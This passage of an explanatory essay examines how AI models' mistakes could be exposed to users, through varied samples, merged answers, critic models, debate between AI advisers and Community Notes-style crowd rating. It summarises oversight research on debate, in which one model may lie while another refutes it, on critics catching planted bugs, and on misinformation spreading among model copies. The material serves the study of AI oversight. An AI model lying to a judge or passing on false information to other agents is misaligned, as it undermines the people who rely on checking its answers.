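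These similarity scores are hard to interpret because any two replies to the same request will have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. The replies that Jiang and colleagues collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of their similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

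The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of replies, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. But they also found many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, and showed that changing the prompt made the replies more varied. An assistant could therefore ask a model for a range of suggestions instead of sampling the same prompt again. This would help the tenant find a better tone for the letter, but variety alone wouldn't make the legal advice in it correct.

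Shared errors also limit how well one model can check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' leaderboard answers, the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A critic model could likewise miss an error it shares with the assistant.

### Products that show several answers

Some chatbots and websites already let people compare answers. Google's Bard, which opened to the public in 2023, let users look at other drafts of a reply. Chatbot Arena, a website launched the same year, showed replies from two unnamed models side by side and asked users to vote for the better one. Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, a workspace where people can send one prompt to several models and compare the results, such as when writing or coding.

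Showing several answers works well for writing and coding, because people can tell which paragraph they prefer or run both programs. A tenant asking about a deposit may have no way to choose between two confident replies. Side-by-side tools also mostly attract people who already want a comparison.

An assistant could offer the comparison without being asked when its samples disagree. Lee and colleagues suggest showing passages for the two most common answers, along with how often each came up, and highlighting the differences. For the tenant, it would help to highlight that one reply says the landlord can't charge after two years in Davis, while the other says the paint still had some life left. The tenant could then check that one point without comparing every paragraph.

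### The trouble with merging answers

Another way to reduce how much people have to read is to merge the answers into one. The programmer Andrej Karpathy built a tool called LLM Council for this in 2025. Several models answer a question and rank one another's replies, and then a "chairman" model writes a final version. Users can still open the separate replies, but anyone who reads only the final version sees just one answer.

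A merged answer can hide an important disagreement. Suppose eight of ten samples give the tenant California's general rule on wear and tear, and two mention the Davis guideline. A summary of what most samples share would leave the guideline out. One that compromises between the samples might advise the tenant to offer half of the $900, which no sample recommended.

Merging can also spread an error if the models talk to one another first. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a short passage with false information to one or more of three copies of the same model, then had the three discuss a question. No copy was told to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers drew three separate samples, gave the same number of them the false passage, and took a majority vote without discussion.

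When one of the three copies had the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than the simple vote. On questions about moral judgement it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the copies voted after their discussion. The two copies without the passage can outvote the third in a simple vote, but in a discussion the third sometimes persuades one of them.

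The result mostly reversed when two or all three copies had the false passage. A simple vote then tended to confirm the mistake, while discussion let the copies reconsider and was up to 24 points more accurate. In both cases, the misinformed copies spread their answer mainly because they disagreed with the others more often, not because they were unusually persuasive.

The researchers used the passages that misled models most, and open models weaker than today's leading assistants, so the effects may differ in size for those assistants, but the dilemma probably remains. A simple vote is safer if one copy has read a bad blog post about deposits, but if two copies have missed the Davis guideline and one has found it, a discussion is more likely to get the guideline into the final answer. The company running the assistant won't know in advance which case it faces.

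Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning the models that the extra information might be unreliable, which helped in both situations. Under voting, the warning restored up to 18 points of accuracy, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

Tsuchiya and Baba also suggest that AIs could argue with each other before presenting their advice, but warn that filtering out too much disagreement could leave people more reliant on the result. When the editors of Wikipedia's recession article merged their positions, they avoided this problem by stating in the text that definitions vary. A merged answer to the tenant about repainting could likewise state that two of the ten samples cited a Davis guideline, and link to it.

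## Do readers judge better when a critic model objects?

When two answers disagree, the tenant has to find the point of conflict and then settle it. A critic model can at least identify the point. One model answers the question. The software then sends the question and answer to another model, or to the same model in a fresh session, and instructs it to find the most serious specific fault. The user sees the objection below the answer. If the assistant promises the tenant the full $900, the critic might object that the answer assumes nobody damaged the walls. The tenant remembers the marker pen and can tell at once that the objection matters.

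A critic model's objection is weaker evidence of a mistake than a forum member's, though the two look alike. Most forum members scroll past an answer they agree with, so when one of them objects, something may well be wrong. A critic model that has to object every time will criticize even a perfect answer.

### Origins in AI training

Critic models come from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is based on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

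The game narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose one debater lies about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range and points to the half where the count is wrong. They keep splitting the range this way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. An objection to the advice about the deposit is most useful when it narrows the dispute in a similar way, for instance by pointing the tenant to the one Davis guideline that decides the matter.

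One objection isn't always enough for a judge to decide well. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

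Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Once trained, the models could answer users without a debate. Under the original proposal, the tenant would still have seen a single answer, though ideally a more honest one.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether written criticism helps people evaluate AI output. They trained a model to criticise summaries, including some in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. About 71% of the criticisms they made with help were valid, compared with 73% without, so the help didn't make them noticeably more careless. With help, they also rated ordinary model-written summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6, and some of that drop was probably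 deserved. But the researchers had asked everyone to look for faults, so the experiment can't show how a casual reader would react.

OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and trained a model on ratings of critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented bugs more often than they did. Its longer critiques were more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, because they could recognise and delete some of the bad comments. The tenant would have more trouble recognising bad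 objections about housing law.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures don't cover the same mix of answers, because CriticGPT chose which ones to challenge. Most of its objections also didn't seriously lower the rating.

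### What critic models catch now

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones find many more flaws. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, one system found 64% of critical flaws, the most of any system tested, while human reviewers found 31%. About 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with 16.2% for another system. All the invented flaws were minor.

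False alarms are still common in some fields. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of chip designs rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to approve or reject another model's work. When the reviewers also saw a detailed record of how that model had done the work, they caught errors as reliably as before but rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. Some models didn't have this problem.

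Other tests found almost no false alarms. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), several recent models rejected all 18 flawed items in one set and none of the 18 valid ones, though with so few items the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, including some requests based on a false premise. In a matched sample, the models noticed the false premise in 49.45% of the flawed requests and objected to 0.55% of the sound ones.

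Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The models in *RPCBench* had to raise problems unprompted while helping someone, and models tend to leave problems unmentioned in that role. A model acting as a reviewer looks for faults. Models also differ in how readily they object, and *MMPCBench* (2026) reports that models that catch more errors can also raise more false alarms. None of these tests covers everyday advice, so nobody knows the two rates for questions about deposits.

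### Two advisers against one

Catching a mistake is useful only if the reader believes the critic. The closest evidence on this comes from experiments comparing debate with consultancy, where a single adviser goes unopposed.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, which cited sources and answered their questions, and then judged the claim again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

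In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in researching them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, and each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. Each person took part in only one session.

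| Group | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mostly by protecting judgements that were already right. People with mainstream views switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptics, the advantage of debate was not statistically significant.

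Debate also gave people a better sense of how sure to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which people heard a single adviser. Somebody who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

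In Carro and colleagues' study, 21% of the people who read a debate switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. With a single adviser, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one. The single adviser still raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

That study is less conclusive than it looks from its headline figures. Only 92 people answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and only 80 did so with a single adviser. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. With groups this small, the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

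Human judges were most accurate when their judgments were combined. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them in threes after they had judged it, and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Some participants also discussed the debate in a chat room, but their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Combining separate judgments therefore seems to work at least as well as discussion, but the tenant in a private chat has no other people's judgments to combine with their own.

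Earlier experiments had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite two 2022 studies led by Alicia Parrish, in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. They also cite *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), in which weaker AI models served as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate has done better in studies where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

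Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change a settled belief. This fits the earlier interpretation of the video experiment, that people followed a wrong assistant because they had nothing to check it against. So an objection that quotes the Davis guideline should help the tenant more than one that calls the answer overconfident.

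### When the assistant is usually right

The single advisers in both experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong that often. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advisers, so we can roughly estimate how people would do with a better one. People were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, people would have been right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%), compared with 70% after a debate. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if that adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

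This is a little unfair to debate, because the participants had no reason to favour either debater. A tenant would know which side the assistant had taken and could give it more credit. A better test starts with a user who believes the assistant and then sees an objection. Showing objections makes such users more accurate overall when:

(1 − *p*) × *h* × *c* > *p* × *f* × *a*

Here *p* is the share of answers that are right. The critic objects to a share *h* of the wrong answers (its hit rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). After an objection, a share *c* of users switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and a share *a* switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

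Rahman and colleagues' results suggest two pairs of values for *c* and *a*. Their totals imply that in the debates, 44.8% of people who started wrong ended right, and 15.2% of those who started right ended wrong. When a single adviser argued against a person's view, the figures were 74.7% and 50.7%. The debate figures fit a chat in which the assistant defends its answer against the critic, and the single-adviser figures fit one in which the critic has the last word.

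Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The table shows how many questions its users end up answering correctly. The rates in the first three rows are invented, and those in the last row come from *RPCBench*.

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Assistant defends its answer | Critic has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects every time | 100% | 100% | 808 | 518 |
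| Eager | 90% | 40% | 886 | 785 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 913 | 899 |
| Reluctant | 49.45% | 0.55% | 921 | 934 |

Without a critic, the users would have had 900 right answers. The critic that objects every time leaves them with far fewer, because nine in ten of the answers it objects to are correct. Even when the assistant defends its answers, this critic would help only if the assistant were right less than about 75% of the time. The reluctant critic gives the best result, even though it misses half the mistakes.

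For a critic with a 60% hit rate, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is about 20% if the assistant defends its answer and about 10% if it doesn't. These limits fall sharply as the assistant becomes more accurate, to about 4% and 2% for one that is right 98% of the time.

The worst figures are probably too pessimistic, because Rahman and colleagues chose claims whose false versions sounded plausible, and the advisers who were wrong argued hard and cited sources. A false objection to simple advice about paint might convince far fewer people. On the other hand, the calculation assumes only two possible answers, which could make it too optimistic. A tenant who rejects bad advice about how much to demand from the landlord might settle on another wrong amount.

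There is some direct evidence that people doubt AI output needlessly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's plans and drafts, and counted unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors. People tended to judge the output more accurately when it contained errors than when it didn't. This may be because people looking for faults also find them in good work.

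### Deciding when to object

An AI devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not that view is sound. This may suit a committee where nobody wants to disagree first, and *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes such a system for groups. The tenant's assistant would do better to show the critic's objections only when they are well supported.

OpenAI follows this principle with the code reviewer in Codex, its programming tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have the highest possible value by this formula:

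value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right. Even a true comment, such as one about a typo in somebody's private notes, can be worthless by this measure. OpenAI uses a more sensitive checker to train its models, because a machine doesn't lose patience with false alarms.

The moderate critic in the table would raise 150 objections per 1,000 answers, and 60 of them would be right. When it objects, the chance that the assistant is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. Suppose again that half an hour of checking catches 80% of mistakes and a mistake costs the tenant $900. Checking is then worth $72 on average before the critic runs, $288 after it objects and $34 if it doesn't object. So the tenant should respond to an objection by looking up the rule. Most of the harm in the table comes from people who change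 their minds because of the objection alone.

Software needs a way to estimate whether an objection is worth showing. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to score how likely an answer was to contain a flaw, separately from writing the critique, so a company could request a critique only when the score was high. The company could also have another model read the dispute and decide whether the objection was valid. But AI judges respond to debates unpredictably. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

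Whatever method it uses, a company should compare the results with and without a critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) recommends this after finding that a critic sometimes worsened an automated search for machine-learning models. The advice should apply even more to a product that can mislead people.

Another option is to let users ask for an objection. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested second opinions in experiments where people used AI recommendations to judge the sentiment of texts. The final experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could choose whether to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one overrelied on the AI less than comparable people who never saw any, and they didn't reject more of its good advice. However, this happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often, which a critic that always disagrees would not do. The option to ask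 also helps only if the tenant already suspects a problem.

### Choosing the critic

An assistant's own model can act as the critic, although it may share the assistant's mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a different model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude and models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them in fresh sessions, without the conversation that had produced them.

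Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 performed about equally well but found partly different errors. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Google's small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song matched findings to errors partly by keywords, which may have missed some correct findings, but even the best pair left more than 40% of the errors unmatched.

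*RTLReviewBench* also recommends combining different models instead of asking one model repeatedly. Its largest improvement came from the simpler change of having the reviewer write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A model that starts with "reject" then has to justify a verdict it gave before doing any reasoning.

Whether a critic can check its objections may matter more than which company made it. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read a program's other files and run the code. The nearest equivalent for the tenant's critic would be to search the web for local rules on repainting before objecting, and drop the objection if it found nothing.

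### Before or after the user has a view

In both debate experiments, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's, people gave their own answer before they heard any advice. Users of an assistant often have no opinion until they read its answer, so they might react to an objection differently.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much an earlier judgement can matter. It compared two ways of combining people with AI on ten datasets. In one, people made a choice and then saw the AI's advice. In the other, a person and the AI chose independently, and a second person broke any tie. When the AI was wrong and contradicted a person's first choice, people rejected its advice 80% of the time. The tiebreakers, who had made no earlier choice, rejected the wrong option only 47% of the time. But people who had already chosen also tended to reject the AI's advice when it was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time,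 using tiebreakers was more accurate overall.

If critics work the same way, an objection will have less effect on a tenant who has already settled on demanding the full $900. The tenant will be less likely to be misled by a false objection, but also less likely to be corrected by a true one. Rahman and colleagues found something similar in their debates, where 61.5% of people who started out wrong with low confidence ended up right, compared with 33.3% of those who started out wrong with high confidence.

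So the best time to show an objection depends on how reliable the critic is. If the critic rarely raises false alarms, its objection should probably appear beside the answer, before the tenant has settled on a view. A less reliable critic's objection could appear later, when the tenant is about to act on the advice, for instance by asking the assistant to draft the letter. This is still a guess, because neither debate experiment varied the timing.

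### Do people want to hear objections?

Programmers seem to like critic models. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though these came only from people who chose to react. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. They may have ignored the rest because the comments were wrong, or correct but not worth the effort.

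Song mentions that OpenAI has since released a tool that lets one company's model review another's work inside a coding assistant. Such products suit programming, where people expect colleagues to review their work and can run the code to see which model is right. A tenant who hoped for good news about the deposit might find such a review irritating, especially since people tend to prefer answers that take their side. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures that reduce overreliance often make a product less pleasant to use.

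Users can also ignore an objection. Carro and colleagues paid participants to read the debates. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, along with some others to balance the groups. The results therefore largely exclude people in a hurry, who are common among users of assistants. For them, one sentence about the marker pen would probably work better than three rounds of argument.

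People can also read too much into a critic's silence. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the example with 1,000 questions, 40 of the 850 answers that the moderate critic leaves unchallenged are wrong. A tenant who sees "no objections found" under the promise of $900 has less reason than before to check it, but still has a 1 in 21 chance of being misled.

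## How does Community Notes choose which corrections to show, and do they work?

In Community Notes, volunteers on X, rather than a critic model, write the objections, called notes. They also rate one another's notes, and software uses those ratings to decide which notes everyone else sees. This can work only if ordinary people are reasonably good at telling true claims from false ones.

### Can ordinary readers judge what is true?

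*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers' accuracy ratings of news articles with the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople. Facebook's systems had flagged the 207 articles for fact-checking. Three professionals researched every article in detail, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headlines and opening lines.

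The three professionals gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49.3% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. Groups of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly lower than the professionals' correlation with one another. Groups of 22 reached 0.66. Groups of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time.

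This comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because an average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them. The groups of 22 would have a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between two professionals. That is still impressive, since the laypeople had read only a headline and a few lines. The groups did much worse on articles where the professionals disagreed.

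According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), a 2024 review by Martel and colleagues similarly concluded that small, diverse groups can generally identify misinformation about as precisely as professionals.

The laypeople in the Facebook experiment rated articles the researchers gave them, whereas contributors on X choose their own targets. According to the summary in *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023), a 2022 study by Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors were more likely to write negative notes about their political opponents' tweets and to rate their opponents' notes as unhelpful. This has some benefits, since opponents have a motive to look for mistakes, like the landlords in the tenant's forum thread. But a simple count of votes may mostly measure which side has more raters.

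### From sign-up to published note

Suppose a landlord in Davis posts on X that tenants must always pay for repainting when they move out. Only contributors can write or rate notes about the post. In 2022, when the system was still a US pilot, contributors needed a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of the site's rules. According to Twitter, as X was then called, new contributors had to start by rating other people's notes. They earned points for reliably identifying which were helpful, and could write their own once they had five points. Contributors who repeatedly wrote unhelpful notes could temporarily lose the right to write them.

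A contributor who sees the landlord's post can write a short note, which must cite an outside source such as the City of Davis guideline. Since July 2024, other users have been able to request a note. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each, enough for X to alert its top note writers. Contributors wrote notes on 53.6% of these posts, but most of the notes would probably have appeared without the requests.

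Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can select reasons, such as clarity or bias. According to X's help page, the company's staff cannot edit notes, although the landlord could request an additional review. If the note scores high enough, it appears directly below the post, where everyone can read it without clicking.

### How the software scores a note

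Until 28 February 2022, Twitter's software accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large group of like-minded contributors could push a note through on its own. Twitter then switched to bridging, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the system's original name), explain how the company's software predicts each rating:

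predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The constant *μ* reflects how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint factor is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ. If they have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms explain.

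The software infers contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings instead of asking which side they are on. It chooses values for the model's terms that closely reproduce those ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the original version, this penalty was five times as heavy for *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ as for the viewpoint factors. The software therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint, and a note scores well only if raters with different viewpoints liked it.

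X publishes a note when its score reaches 0.40. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues confirmed that this threshold still applied to notes written up to June 2026, although a published note can fall to 0.39 and stay published. X now uses several variants of the scoring model, and the four main ones account for 89.4% of published notes.

The original version also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes. After a first round of scoring, it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then scored the notes again. It marked notes with a final score of −0.08 or lower as unhelpful, and notes between −0.08 and 0.40 needed more ratings.

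### Two notes about repainting

Suppose two contributors write notes on the landlord's post. One writes Note A, "False. Landlords can never charge for repainting." The other writes in Note B that under the Davis guideline, tenants typically owe nothing for repainting after two years unless they damaged the walls. Eighty tenants and 20 landlords rate both notes.

| | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve | Overall approval | Score |
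|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 82% | 0.35 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0.50 |

To calculate the scores, assume that the software has learned to give tenants a viewpoint factor of +1 and landlords −1, that *μ* is 0.20, and that no rater is more generous than another. For note A, the terms then have to satisfy two equations:

tenants: 0.20 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1.00

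landlords: 0.20 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.10

The solution is *i*ₙ = 0.35 and *f*ₙ = 0.45. For note B, both equations equal 0.70, so *i*ₙ = 0.50 and *f*ₙ = 0. A majority vote would pick note A, but bridging picks note B, the only one to reach 0.40. (Under Twitter's old 84% rule, note A would have fallen short by two ratings.)

In effect, the software averages the approval rates of the two groups, whatever their sizes. If another 1,000 tenants approved of note A, its overall approval would rise to 98% but its score wouldn't increase. The example leaves out the penalty for large terms. Applying the original penalties to every rating would lower the scores to about 0.29 for note A and 0.41 for note B, so note B would only just qualify.

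The software also has to account for the fact that tenants and landlords tend to disagree. It normally gives each rater a single viewpoint factor, which on X probably reflects party politics more than views on housing. If tenants and landlords had the same mix of political views, the software would count the approval of note A as coming from all sides and give the note a score of 0.62. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite *Two Fault Lines* (2026) as evidence that the system may work badly on topics where people disagree along more than one line.

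There are reasons to use only one factor, though. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that a typical contributor rates fewer than 1% of notes, so adding factors could make the estimates less reliable. They also note that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress voting.

Bridging doesn't check whether a note is true. Note B is more accurate, but the software would have produced the same scores if note A had been correct and the landlords had disliked it because it cost them money.

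### Does bridging choose better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on users who weren't contributors. In December 2021, they showed 7,387 people potentially misleading tweets with or without notes. People who saw a note that the bridging model had selected were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. They were 22% less likely to agree if the old 84% rule had selected the note.

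The 41% is probably too high, because the team used this survey to choose between several models, and the best result of several is usually partly due to luck. When they tested the chosen model again in April 2022, with new notes and 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%. The notes worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. In the December survey, Republicans rated the bridging model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

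*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The contributors' behaviour seemed to change more clearly. They disagreed more often, with negative interactions rising from 32% to 39% of the total, but a measure of how neatly they split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the points system might explain the extra negativity, because spotting an obvious flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it. The number of contributors was also growing, so the new software may not have caused all of these changes.

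### What notes do to belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues also ran an experiment during normal use of Twitter, randomly choosing which users could see notes. Users who could see them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that notes change what readers do, but the result applies only to people who see a post after its note appears.

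Less encouragingly, the survey found that notes had no significant effect on whether people called a tweet accurate, though they did make people less likely to agree with its main claim. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. Someone who resents paying for damage might likewise read note B and still think that the landlord had a point about tenants.

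Later studies of real posts report larger effects on sharing. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found notes cut the rate of retweets by nearly half and another that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average. It also cites evidence that users are up to 80% more likely to delete a post once it has a note. Researchers didn't assign notes at random in these studies, so the estimates depend on how well they accounted for other differences between posts.

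Chuai and colleagues, citing Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), report that users often trust notes more than professional fact-checks. This may be partly because a note explains what is wrong, while a platform's own label may only call a post false or disputed.

When both kinds of correction include an explanation, the difference may disappear. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 X users false claims about homelessness, followed by corrections that looked like either Community Notes or posts from Reuters Fact Check. Average belief in the false claims fell from 55.0% to 47.4% after the notes and from 55.4% to 49.2% after the Reuters posts, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers wrote all the corrections, so the experiment tested how people respond to the format, not whether volunteers write good notes. Every participant saw a correction,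 so some of the drop might have come from asking the same question twice.

### Late corrections

In a survey experiment, people see the note when they read the post, but on X the note may appear after most readers have seen the post. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that a note appears an average of 26 hours after its post, while half of a post's reposts happen in about the first six hours.

If reposting kept slowing at that rate, the share of all reposts that a note could prevent would be:

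share prevented = *r* × 2^(−delay ÷ 6)

Here *r* is the share of later reposts that the note prevents, and the delay is in hours. A note that halved later reposts would prevent 35% of all reposts if it appeared after three hours, but only 2.5% after 26. Reposts of real posts don't decline this regularly, and some posts become popular again days later. An average delay also doesn't show how many notes arrive quickly, and those notes probably provide most of the benefit.

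This could explain why some research finds little effect. According to Vu and Saling, *Did the roll-out of community notes reduce engagement with misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that it did not, and contributors generally can't correct posts before they go viral. That is compatible with large effects on individual posts, because a note that appears late can sharply reduce further reposts and still barely change the total.

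Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, studied 30,791 English-language notes about health. The first note typically appeared 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict on it came 7.2 hours after that. The first note took at most 3.4 hours in the fastest quarter of cases and more than two days in the slowest tenth.

Professional fact-checkers can be slow too, since their work goes through editing and cross-checks, but studies differ on whether they are slower than Community Notes contributors. Vu and Saling cite research in which contributors were faster on average. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which contributors were faster than professionals in less than 6% of cases. Contributors may look fast partly because they can cite a check that a professional has already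 published.

Community Notes could save time by learning more from each rating. X's basic model gives everyone's judgement of quality equal weight after allowing for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues instead gave more weight to people whose past ratings had tracked quality well. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on notes with many raters. Their version can't speed up the first stage, when somebody has to notice the post and write a note.

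### Notes that readers never see

Most notes never appear under a post. X's software had rated 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 as helpful and 3.5% as unhelpful, while the other 87.1% still needed more ratings, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. The helpful share has generally fallen since May 2024.

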